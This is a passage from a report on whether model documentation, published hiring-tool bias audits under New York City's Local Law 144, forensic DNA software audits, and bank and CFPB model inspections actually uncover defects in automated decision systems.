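The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered a less charitable explanation for thin paperwork. She studied how US employers responded to civil rights laws and argued that many created policies, offices and complaint procedures that made them look fair, whether or not these changed how managers treated people. Courts came to accept these structures as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. The legal scholar Ari Waldman argued similarly that in privacy programmes, completed assessments and training records can take the place of changes to the product.

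*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) turns the idea into an economic model. Firms settle for "proxy compliance" when visible signals cost less than fixing the problem and regulators can act only on evidence they can verify. As an invented example, suppose finding and repairing a fault costs 100,000 euros, and the fine for leaving it in place is 1 million. If an inspector has a 5% chance of discovering the fault, the expected fine is 50,000 euros, so a firm that cares only about cost will write the file and leave the AI model alone. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected fine is 200,000 euros and the repair is cheaper. On this view, whether documentation improves an AI model depends on whether anyone later checks the model itself.

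The 200-page report and the one-line answers fit this theory, but they fit equally well with the explanation that staff would like to find faults but lack the time, tools and training. The difference matters for lawmakers because better forms would help willing staff, whereas a firm that cares only about appearances would use them to produce more convincing documents.

### Whether better prompts lead to better checks

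Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, directly tested a better documentation form. They asked 16 people who had built models to complete and update a model card. Half used DocML, a tool that describes what belongs in each section, points out empty sections and links the text to the relevant code. The researchers had planted three errors in the card, each of which contradicted the code.

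Three of the eight people with the tool added a section on ethics, and none of the eight without it did. All three noted that the model used sensitive information, such as race, and one also described how it might affect two groups of people. A reviewer could use such a note to decide what to test. But if three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, all three would have landed in the tool group by luck one time in ten:

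(8 × 7 × 6) / (16 × 15 × 14) = 0.1

The tool did not help people find errors. Those who had it fixed 9 of a possible 24, and those without it fixed 10. A technical problem kept one of the tool's eight users from having it until the end of the last task. That person was among the three who wrote about ethics, and was the only one in the group to fix two errors. The planted errors were in the document, so the experiment could not show whether the tool helps people find faults in a model.

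Good documentation may help its readers more than its writers. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 engineers and students a plan for facial recognition in jewellery shops, with 171 sample photos, mostly of white men. Eleven also received a datasheet stating that the photos came from a mostly white and male source. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. If the datasheet had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time.

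One participant joked through most of the datasheet, but on reading that nobody had analysed the impact on the people in the photos, said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". An admission like this can make a reader stop and think, but only if the writer is willing to include it.

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022), which draws on work with teams at Google, gives the most favourable account of writers discovering problems. One team was building a set of biographies from many countries to test translation models. Writing the documentation took about 20 hours and made the team reconsider how it had selected the data. The team changed its design, which delayed the project. Experts who discussed the document with the team also pointed out that gender was hard to determine from the data, which helped the team settle on a definition based on the words in each text. All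 five steps seem to have worked here, probably because the dataset was unfinished and its creators wrote the document themselves. However, the project started because some models were guessing gender from names, a fault engineers had noticed before anyone wrote the document.

A second Google team documented its image dataset after completing it, and the document showed that nearly 40% of the labels for people's apparent age were "unknown". When reviewers questioned the figure, the team checked it and found nothing wrong. The figure was fairly typical of such datasets, partly because many people appeared tiny in the images.

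*Governance-as-Code* (2026) examines two business systems already in use. It compares software that checks compliance with the AI Act to lawyers and engineers doing the same review by hand. The failures they found were "latent in, but not flagged by" the documents the teams already kept. The teams had apparently written down the relevant facts without recognising the problem, so the fourth step failed. These were failures to meet the Act's requirements, and some may have been gaps in procedure rather than defects in a model.

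### Time, confidence and defects

Practitioners' reports of the time they spent or the confidence they gained say little about whether they found a defect.

| Study | Time | Confidence | Specific defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Groth | Weeks a year for one report | Wide awareness of the GDPR, less of the AI Act | Asked for one example; no count |
| Heger and colleagues | Participants saw it as time lost from valued work | One engineer hoped datasheets would make colleagues less afraid to use data | No count |
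| *From Obligation to Specification* | Under 10 hours a month for 7 of 15 | Respondents rated their own knowledge of the Act | Not a survey topic |
| *Data Cards* | About 20 hours for one document | Clearer discussions with experts | One design problem, one false alarm |

None of these studies counted the defects practitioners found in deployed models while writing a document. The two cases in *Data Cards* concern datasets, and *Governance-as-Code* credits its findings to reviewers and software. Practitioners' confidence is a poor substitute for this count. The engineer in Heger's study wanted colleagues to stop fearing a disciplinary committee, but people who feel protected by a completed form may check their data less carefully.

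Self-reports can err in both directions. Staff may exaggerate how careful they are, or keep quiet about a serious fault they found for fear of harming their employer. Wang and Groth promised anonymity and met most participants informally beforehand to reduce this fear, but they could not inspect the companies' systems to verify the answers. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

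The samples probably make documentation look more useful than it is in an average firm. Wang and Groth recruited through professional networks and AI events, mostly from large companies, and Heger's participants all worked for one employer. Pushkarna and colleagues described their own method at their own company. A firm that lets researchers study it is also likely to take documentation more seriously than one that refuses.

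Firms could collect the missing evidence with little extra work. The change log that Annex IV requires will record major repairs to a high-risk system, and a team could note which repairs began with a question in the technical documentation.

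## Reading a published bias audit

Few of the vendor forms, model cards and register entries that researchers have examined contain figures a reader could check. New York City's Local Law 144 requires them. Once a year, an independent auditor must compare how a hiring tool treats different groups, and the employer must post a summary online. The audits cover only one kind of defect, unequal results, but anyone can read the summaries.

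### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. Employers and employment agencies must notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which has enforced the law since July 2023. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's alert *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

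These duties fall on the employer. Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, who trains and maintains the model and would have to repair it, but the vendor has no duties under the law.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor starts with selection rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is:

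0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

This tool just meets the four-fifths rule, and would fail it if one fewer woman had been selected. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial or ethnic group and for each combination of sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 for Black women complies as long as it publishes the figure and meets its other duties.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92. If the employer then interviews only the top 200, of whom 130 are men and 70 are women, the ratio at the interview cutoff is 0.07 / 0.13, or about 0.54. Nobody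 in this example has broken a rule or made a mistake, but a reader of the audit would think the tool treats men and women almost alike.

### Why most employers have posted nothing

The first difficulty is finding an audit. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

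The study cannot show that the other employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software on similar applicants while only one of them needs an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and outsiders have no formal way under the law to challenge that decision.

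Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no audit and cannot tell whether there should have been one. The employer may not use a tool, may not know about the law, or may believe the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report where job seekers don't look, or sent the notices by email. It may also have seen the results and decided not to publish them.

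Ben Fichter, whose firm had audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said many employers told him that New York City's law did not cover their tool because the tool did not entirely replace human decisions. His remarks come from a newspaper interview described by NYSSCPA, an accountants' society, in *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. At $1,500 a day, a year without one would cost at most $547,500 if the city counted one violation per day. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published low ratio would give the plaintiff a first piece of evidence. Published audits are therefore probably a favourable sample, because an employer with a ratio of 0.5 has more to lose by publishing than one with 0.95, and so more reason to look for a reading of the law's definition that excludes its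 tool.

### What 116 audits contained

The fullest study of the published audits is *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, who collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central list and employers put the reports in different places. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports by 31 organisations, which contained 116 audits because one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software.

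| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No date of first use that the researchers could identify, though the law requires one | 86% |
| Sex or race missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No job or position that the researchers could identify | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

The last figure seems to conflict with Wright's study, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Both can be true, because each audit contains many ratios. Two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations make 23. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of at least one low ratio in a full audit would be:

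1 − 0.96²³ ≈ 61%

Real ratios are not independent, but the calculation still shows why "at least one below 0.8" is a weak signal. In small groups, chance alone can produce such a ratio. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants in the long run and treats everyone alike. In a group of 40, it will still select fewer than 16 people, which is below four-fifths of the overall rate, about 8% of the time. In a group of 400, a ratio that low would almost never occur by chance, so a reader should check the group's size before looking at its ratio.

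The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not from comparing men with women overall. When Gerchick and colleagues counted each breakdown involving race as a separate result, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8, and in 41% of those a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of that for White applicants. The rest showed no clear trend. This pattern is suggestive, and people outside the industry could not have said this much about these tools before the law. It does not establish discrimination, because the audits don't show whether the tools' scores predict who will do the job well.

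The law compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. Ratios above 1 appear when an auditor picks a different comparison group. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 0.38, 0.45 and 0.6, and the third is very small, the first group's ratio is 0.63 when compared with the third group but 0.84 if the auditor excludes that group as a comparison. The law also lets auditors omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

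The source of the data matters even more. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which the other 9% used. The law allows test data when there are too few real records. In some of the audits that used test data, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. If every group's scores come from the same generator, the groups will do about equally well however biased the real tool is. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

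Real records have a different problem because auditors may pool them from several employers. If ten employers of equal size use the same tool, nine might select half of the men and half of the women, while the tenth selects half of the men and 30% of the women. Together they would select 50% of the men and 48% of the women, so all ten could publish a ratio of 0.96, even though the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.6. An employer can even rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Readers of the published audits often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them.

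Pooling also makes the evidence look larger than it is. The researchers found that audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably contained results from the same underlying analyses. The overlap could be a legitimate result of pooling, but a job seeker who felt reassured after reading all four audits might have seen the same results each time.

### When applicants do not state their sex or race

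Applicants can usually decline to give their sex or race, and auditors leave those who decline out of the ratios. In several audits, more applicants declined than answered.

To see what this could hide, take a group with 100 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 45. Another 20 applicants did not state their group. The most selected group has a rate of 0.5, so the published ratio is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Now suppose that all 20 belong to the group in question. If the tool rejected them all, the group's rate falls to 45 / 120, or 0.375. If it selected them all, the rate rises to 65 / 120, or about 0.54. With *a* known applicants, *s* of them selected and *x* unknown, the selection rate must lie between these limits:

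s / (a + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Dividing both limits by 0.5 gives a range of 0.75 to 1.08 for the impact ratio. The true ratio could therefore be below the four-fifths line, even though the published ratio is 0.9.

Gerchick and colleagues did this for every audit that disclosed how many applicants were missing. For 70% of the impact ratios, the lower limit was below 0.8. This figure assumes that all the missing applicants come from one group, which they caution is unlikely in practice. When they assumed instead that missing applicants were distributed among the groups like the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The calculation also leaves the other groups' rates unchanged. The 70% is best read as the share of ratios that the published data cannot settle, not as a rate of hidden discrimination.

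The auditor could settle many of them by also publishing how many of the unidentified applicants the tool selected, which the employer knows. Suppose the tool selected 10 of the 20. The worst case is now that the 10 it rejected all belong to the group, which gives a rate of 45 / 110.

| What the reader assumes or knows about the 20 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All could belong to the group, with any result | 0.75 | 1.08 |
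| A quarter belong to the group, as among known applicants | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| The tool selected 10, and any of the 20 could belong to the group | 0.82 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the ratio stays above 0.8 without any guess about who the missing applicants are. The law requires auditors to state how many are missing, but not how the tool treated them.

### What auditors say about their own work

Auditors have also complained about the limits of these audits. Gerchick and colleagues report that auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues (2024) had serious trouble getting the data they thought they needed. The auditors also worried that the law's vague terms would let bad actors pick favourable data or comply in a way that defeats the law's purpose. An employer pays the auditor, but the vendor often controls the model and its records, so both the auditor and the employer may be unable to inspect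 the model.

Some published audits are worded far more confidently than this. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version gave no group sizes. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green.

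A plain verdict could help job seekers, who should not have to work through 23 ratios. Financial auditors must reach a verdict under shared rules, but bias auditors have no such rules, so a "pass" may mean little more than that the auditor finished the calculation.

### What happened after a low ratio

The law does not require anyone to act on a low ratio. DCWP checks whether an employer did the audit and published it. The city's Commission on Human Rights and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforce the ban on discrimination, and the EEOC normally starts from a complaint. The city therefore makes employers disclose information to DCWP that mainly concerns the other two agencies.

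In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received many complaints.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined this work for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

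Even a working hotline would probably have received few useful complaints, because the city relied on rejected applicants to report a defect they could not see from their own cases.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out audits under the law and gains from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same totals.

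These are faults in paperwork, and neither account suggests that the Comptroller's staff tested any of the tools.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It refused to commit to fully investigating the potential violations or to looking for others without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller said the department had that power and rarely used it.

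There is also little sign that employers or vendors acted on their own. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They could compare the ratios in these pairs, but without version numbers they could not tell whether a vendor had changed the tool or the auditor had used different data. They knew of no enforcement action by the city. The Comptroller's audit described enforcement as rare and found that DCWP had not checked whether employers fixed the problems.

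An auditor found the low ratio in applicants' records because the law required the calculation, which answers the first three of the four questions. The last remains unanswered, because neither the study of the 116 audits nor the accounts of the Comptroller's report describe anyone who then repaired or withdrew a tool because of such a result. A vendor that saw a bad result in a draft may have fixed the tool and published only the second result.

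*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers stopped using hiring tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Their decision could have protected applicants from a biased tool or returned them to a biased recruiter. Dropping a tool does not show that anyone had found a defect, because an employer could drop a sound one just to avoid the audit.

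Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says that DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Hoodline reports that a bill introduced earlier in the year would create an office within DCWP to handle complaints about AI. More inspectors could find more missing audits, but they still could not fine an employer under Local Law 144 for a ratio of 0.3 that it had calculated properly and posted on time.

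### Audits of DNA-matching software

A study of forensic software suggests that the failure of New York's audits was part of a more general problem, not just a result of the law being the first of its kind. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined audits of programs that compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA. One such program, STRmix, had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025.

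The crime scene sample often contains DNA from several people. An analyst estimates how many, and the program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample divided by the probability if the suspect did not. A result of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. A wrong estimate of the number of people or a very small amount of DNA can change the result considerably.

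Before using the program in real cases, a laboratory must test it and establish the range of samples for which it works acceptably. It might find, for instance, that results are reliable for mixtures from up to three people. The standard ASB 018, published in 2020, describes how to carry out these tests. Unlike the auditors in New York, the laboratories examine their own systems.

Jin and colleagues analysed five public reports and judged that all five could count as compliant with ASB 018, but the reports fell short of the standard's aims at every stage. The standard's writers wanted laboratories to test the whole system, including the people who use it, but the reports mostly measured the software. They also wanted laboratories to restrict use of the program where it had failed, but the reports avoided calling errors failures and set no such restrictions. The reports also left out details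 an outsider would need to verify the results.

The researchers traced these gaps to the wording of ASB 018. It requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" many matters, which a laboratory can do in a sentence, with little or no testing. It also leaves important terms undefined and treats each part of the audit separately, so a laboratory can record errors in one chapter without drawing any conclusion from them in another. Five reports are a small sample, but they show that the wording permits these gaps.

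A compliant report can do harm. In the US case *Anderson*, the court treated a program's compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit its results. A judge who relied on compliance alone could let a jury hear a result from a kind of sample on which the program had performed badly.

In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, federal courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had established. In *Lewis*, the court admitted some results and excluded others after a similar examination. These audits led to action because the laboratories had written down a limit and a judge had to decide whether the evidence fell within it. A New York employer who publishes a ratio of 0.6 has no such limit to compare it with, and nobody has to make a decision about it.

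### The case for weak audits

The audits did give outsiders data to analyze. Gerchick and colleagues published all the results in one dataset, with the code they used to extract them. Other researchers can now compare tools, auditors and years, and add new audits as they appear. The discoveries about random scores and repeated results came from comparing the audits, much as noyb's discoveries about CRIF came from combining thousands of replies.

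DCWP and the Comptroller took the 32 companies they reviewed from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Without published audits, those lists would not have existed, and the Comptroller could not have shown that DCWP was missing problems.

An investigator could also use the dataset to decide where to begin. If several audits of one vendor's tool show a low ratio for Black applicants, with large groups and little missing data, the EEOC or a lawyer has a reason to ask for the underlying records. The audits would then serve as grounds for suspicion, like CK's credit report. So far this benefit is mostly potential, and the public has learned much more from the dataset about the quality of the audits than about that of the tools.

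### Which changes the evidence supports

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, and the evidence is strongest for those that address faults they saw repeatedly. A city that required employers to send their audits to a public archive would save readers hundreds of hours of searching and stop employers from overwriting old results. Version numbers would let readers see whether a vendor changed a tool after a year of poor results. Auditors should publish the selection rate of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, which takes almost no extra work and can considerably narrow the range of possible ratios. They should also report results at the cutoffs employers actually use and say how much of the data came from the employer in question.

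The audits should also cover more groups. Local Law 144 does not require testing for bias by age or disability. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants, and an audit under Local Law 144 could have found no bias in that system.

Giving auditors more access to the model is a reasonable proposal based on what they told Groves and colleagues, but nobody has compared New York audits done with and without that added access. Bank supervision provides better evidence about its effect.

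The most important change would be to specify what an employer must do when a ratio is low. Jin and colleagues advise standard-setters to specify who is responsible, the minimum they must do, and the steps in between. A hiring law could require an employer with a ratio below 0.8 in a reasonably large group to explain it within a set time, and to check whether another cutoff or version of the tool would select equally good candidates with a smaller gap. The law would not have to ban the tool, since a low ratio can have a lawful explanation.

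Such a rule would also discourage employers from admitting that the law applies to them. If they could still decide this for themselves, more would probably conclude that their tool merely assists a human, and the audits with the lowest ratios would disappear first. The city would first have to narrow that discretion, for example by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement of how it uses the scores, whether or not it thinks it needs an audit.

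## Inspecting a model as a supervisor

Bank supervisors can examine the models they oversee, which auditors in New York often could not do with the hiring tools they reported on. These public officials can demand a model's data, question the people who built it, and restrict its use if it fails their tests. Their inspections are the best evidence on whether people find defects by reading a firm's documents or by testing its models.

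### The steps of an inspection

A full inspection has seven steps. The firm's documents help with all of them, but from the third step on they mostly give the inspector something to test.

| Step | What the documents contribute | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the file | A list of the firm's models, with their purposes and known limits | Asks for whatever is missing |
| Pick models by risk | The amount of lending each model covers, and earlier test results | Chooses the models that matter most or seem weakest |
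| Rerun the results | The version, data and settings behind the reported figures | Runs the model and compares the figures |
| Test on fresh data | A claim about accuracy and a definition of the outcome | Compares predictions with what later happened |
| Compare groups | The cutoff in use and the reason for each input | Calculates results by group and looks for a fairer model |
| Order a correction | The names of the people responsible | Sets a deadline and may restrict the model until then |
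| Return to check | The firm's account of the repair | Repeats the failed test |

In the case of the lender whose program read weekly wages as monthly ones, the technical file would describe the income field correctly, because the staff who wrote it believed the program worked. An inspector could pick 200 of the year's 10,000 refusals at random and recalculate each applicant's income from payslips. She would expect to find the fault in about six cases. A set of 200 explanation letters would contain as many, but each letter goes to a different applicant. The inspector can compare all six cases and see that every applicant was paid weekly. She can then order the lender to fix the program and reconsider all 300 people it wrongly refused. She still needs the file to know that the field should contain monthly income.

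### What 200 investigations found at European banks

Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Many large banks calculate how much they need with their own models, once a supervisor has approved them. For each loan, the models estimate the probability that the borrower will default within a year and the share of the debt the bank would then lose. On a loan of €100,000 with a 2% probability of default and a 40% loss, the bank expects to lose:

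€100,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = €800

The same estimates go into the formula for required capital, so a bank whose estimates are too low holds too little capital. Banks have a reason to prefer low estimates, since capital is expensive.

After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, supervisors worried that banks' models produced different results for similar risks. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began reviewing these models in 2016. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all the banks the ECB directly supervised.

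The banks had too many credit models for the ECB to inspect them all, so it chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst. To judge performance, it used the banks' existing validation and audit results, comparisons between banks, and the opinions of supervisors who knew them. The inspection teams tested a dataset that the bank supplied and interviewed its staff. Model experts who had not taken part in the inspection then checked each draft report, so that similar faults would lead to similar findings.

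The teams recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. A finding can concern a missing procedure or an unclear division of responsibilities as well as a defect, so the total is not a count of defects. Some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the same rules differently. In the 85 investigations of models for households and small businesses, about 7% of the 2,000 findings did not relate to any binding rule.

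Many others did concern wrong or weak estimates. The figures below come from the same 85 investigations.

| Subject | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
| At least one severe finding on the probability of default | 67% |
| At least one severe finding on the expected loss after default, where the team reviewed it | 95% |
| Any finding on how the bank calculated past losses, where the team reviewed them | 100% |
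| Any shortcoming in managing data | 92% |
| A severe shortcoming in managing data | 41% |

The teams criticised the ability of more than half of the models to separate risky borrowers from safe ones. A model that does this badly doesn't meet a bank's needs, even if its average prediction is right.

The faults in calculating losses were often more specific. About 32% of the banks did not explicitly take into account defaulted loans on which they were still trying to recover money. Imagine 100 defaulted loans of equal size. The bank has closed 60 cases, with an average loss of 20%. The other 40 are harder, drag on for years and eventually lose 60%. A bank that counts only the closed cases estimates a loss of 20%, but the true average is:

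0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60% = 36%

Nobody entered a wrong number, and the bank's file could describe the method accurately. An expert reader might notice from the file that the open cases were missing, but she would need the loan records to learn how much the omission mattered.

The ECB could also order corrections. When a fault led a bank to hold too little capital, the ECB immediately restricted the model or demanded a more cautious calculation, and gave the bank time to repair the cause. More than 40% of its orders set a deadline of 12 to 18 months. It issued or prepared 253 decisions, and 74% of them contained at least one restriction on a model. A restriction normally applies until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has met the related orders.

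The ECB estimated that these restrictions, together with model changes it approved during the review, would add 12%, or about €275 billion, to the risk-weighted assets that the inspected models covered. Risk-weighted assets are loans and investments adjusted for their risk, and a bank's required capital is a percentage of them. At the basic international minimum of 8%, the increase requires about €22 billion more capital. Not all of the increase reflects defects that the inspectors found, because some of it came from changes the banks had asked to make. The ECB also concluded that banks could generally keep using their models.

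For the part of the review that covered governance and other general topics, staff relied mainly on papers and questionnaires from 55 banks, along with short visits. They noted 639 departures from the ECB's guide and 45 breaches of existing rules, on matters such as who approved a model change or whether the validation team was independent. The investigations of household and small business models produced an average of 24 findings each, many about the estimates themselves. Staff looked for different things in the two exercises, so the counts do not measure how well each method works.

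The ECB's staff, however, had used both methods, and they called on-site investigation "the most effective approach to detect weaknesses" in models, though they acknowledged that it costs more than a desk review of documents. The ECB had reason to praise inspections after spending years on them, but the faults support its judgment. A reviewer can learn from a file that a validation team reports to the wrong manager, but needs data on who defaulted to learn that a model ranks borrowers badly, unless the bank has already run that test and recorded the result.

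Where the rules let banks design their own methods, the ECB often told them to document and justify their choices better. It was more likely to tell them to change the calculation when the rules were specific. An inspector who thinks a method is weak but has no rule to compare it with may only be able to demand a better explanation.

### US guidance before and after April 2026

American regulators expected banks to do much of this testing themselves. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) summarises its main principle, "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people should examine a model critically and be able to get it changed. To do this, they need the right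 incentives, enough competence and enough influence. For example, an analyst whose bonus depends on the model's launch has the wrong incentives, and one whose objections the sales department can ignore has too little influence.

Model validation under SR 11-7 had three main parts: assessing the model's design, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. Banks were to review every model at least once a year. Their documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and what its limits were. This gave another person a basis for testing the model, a purpose largely missing from the New York law and the vendor forms.

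On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the same three kinds of validation, but it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and lets the timing of validation vary with the model. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring the guidance, though the agencies can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

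The definition of a model is narrower too. The guidance excludes software that follows fixed rules without statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A program that refuses every applicant below a certain income could contain a serious coding error and still fall outside the guidance. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. Banks are supposed to decide for themselves how to control these systems.

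The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk, its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, and a 2021 statement on the models banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. The OCC said the agencies would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. In November 2026 it gave examiners a framework for reviewing that use. Newsroom America reports that the framework does not set new expectations for banks.

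Examiners also have less room to criticise what they find. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, says the change gives banks more of the responsibility for managing risk. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop such limits and warned that they could obstruct the oversight of risks from AI.

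Less attention to paperwork could help if examiners used the time to test models. But a defect can harm applicants without threatening the bank. A large lender that wrongly refuses 300 creditworthy people loses a little profit, and an examiner looking for material financial risks may never review their applications.

### Credit models with unequal results

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects borrowers rather than overseeing banks' finances, did open such files. Its January 2025 *Supervisory Highlights* describes how the bureau's examiners, lawyers, economists and data experts inspected scoring models at credit card and car loan companies.

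At the card lenders, the teams analysed who got credit and at what price, and found that Black and Hispanic applicants had disproportionately negative outcomes compared with white applicants. The analysis suggested that how the lenders built or used their scoring models contributed to some of these disparities.

A lender may have a legitimate business need for such a model, so the teams used freely available software to search for alternative versions with smaller disparities, keeping the lender's machine learning algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a version that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully and predict about as well as the original.

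In a hypothetical case, a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. A search for alternatives might find a version that approves 59% and 51%, a ratio of 0.86, with the same default rate. The lender could document the first model perfectly without anyone learning that the second was possible. The Bureau's examiners found that the card lenders had not searched adequately for such alternatives.

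The Bureau's examiners ordered the lenders to test their models for disparities and to write down the business need each model served. The lenders also had to search for less discriminatory versions, measure how each affected accuracy, and record why they chose the model they did. A lender can complete these records only by running the tests. The lenders had begun to set up the searches, but the Bureau did not report that any of them had replaced a model.

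Some of the car lenders' models used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders kept an input if their analysis suggested it improved accuracy at all, and did not require staff to measure by how much. They had no adequate process for checking whether an input might stand in for race or another characteristic that lenders are not allowed to consider.

Examiners also found that the car lenders had not verified that their method of choosing the reasons stated in refusal letters gave accurate results. The CFPB ordered them to test it. This finding did not show that any score was wrong, but a letter that named the wrong factor would have led an applicant to check the wrong part of her file.

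The Bureau did not name the lenders or publish the size of any gap. It also writes "institutions" in the plural even when a finding concerns only one, so readers can't tell how common these problems were. But its account does show that government examiners found the disparities in lending data and models, and did not need the letters that applicants received.

Federal policy has moved away from this work. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which means unequal results regardless of intent. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that in August 2026 seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special credit programmes for underserved communities. The withdrawal fits the same change of direction, although the guidance did not concern model testing. States can still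 act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did in 2025 when it reached a settlement with the student lender Earnest over its lending models.

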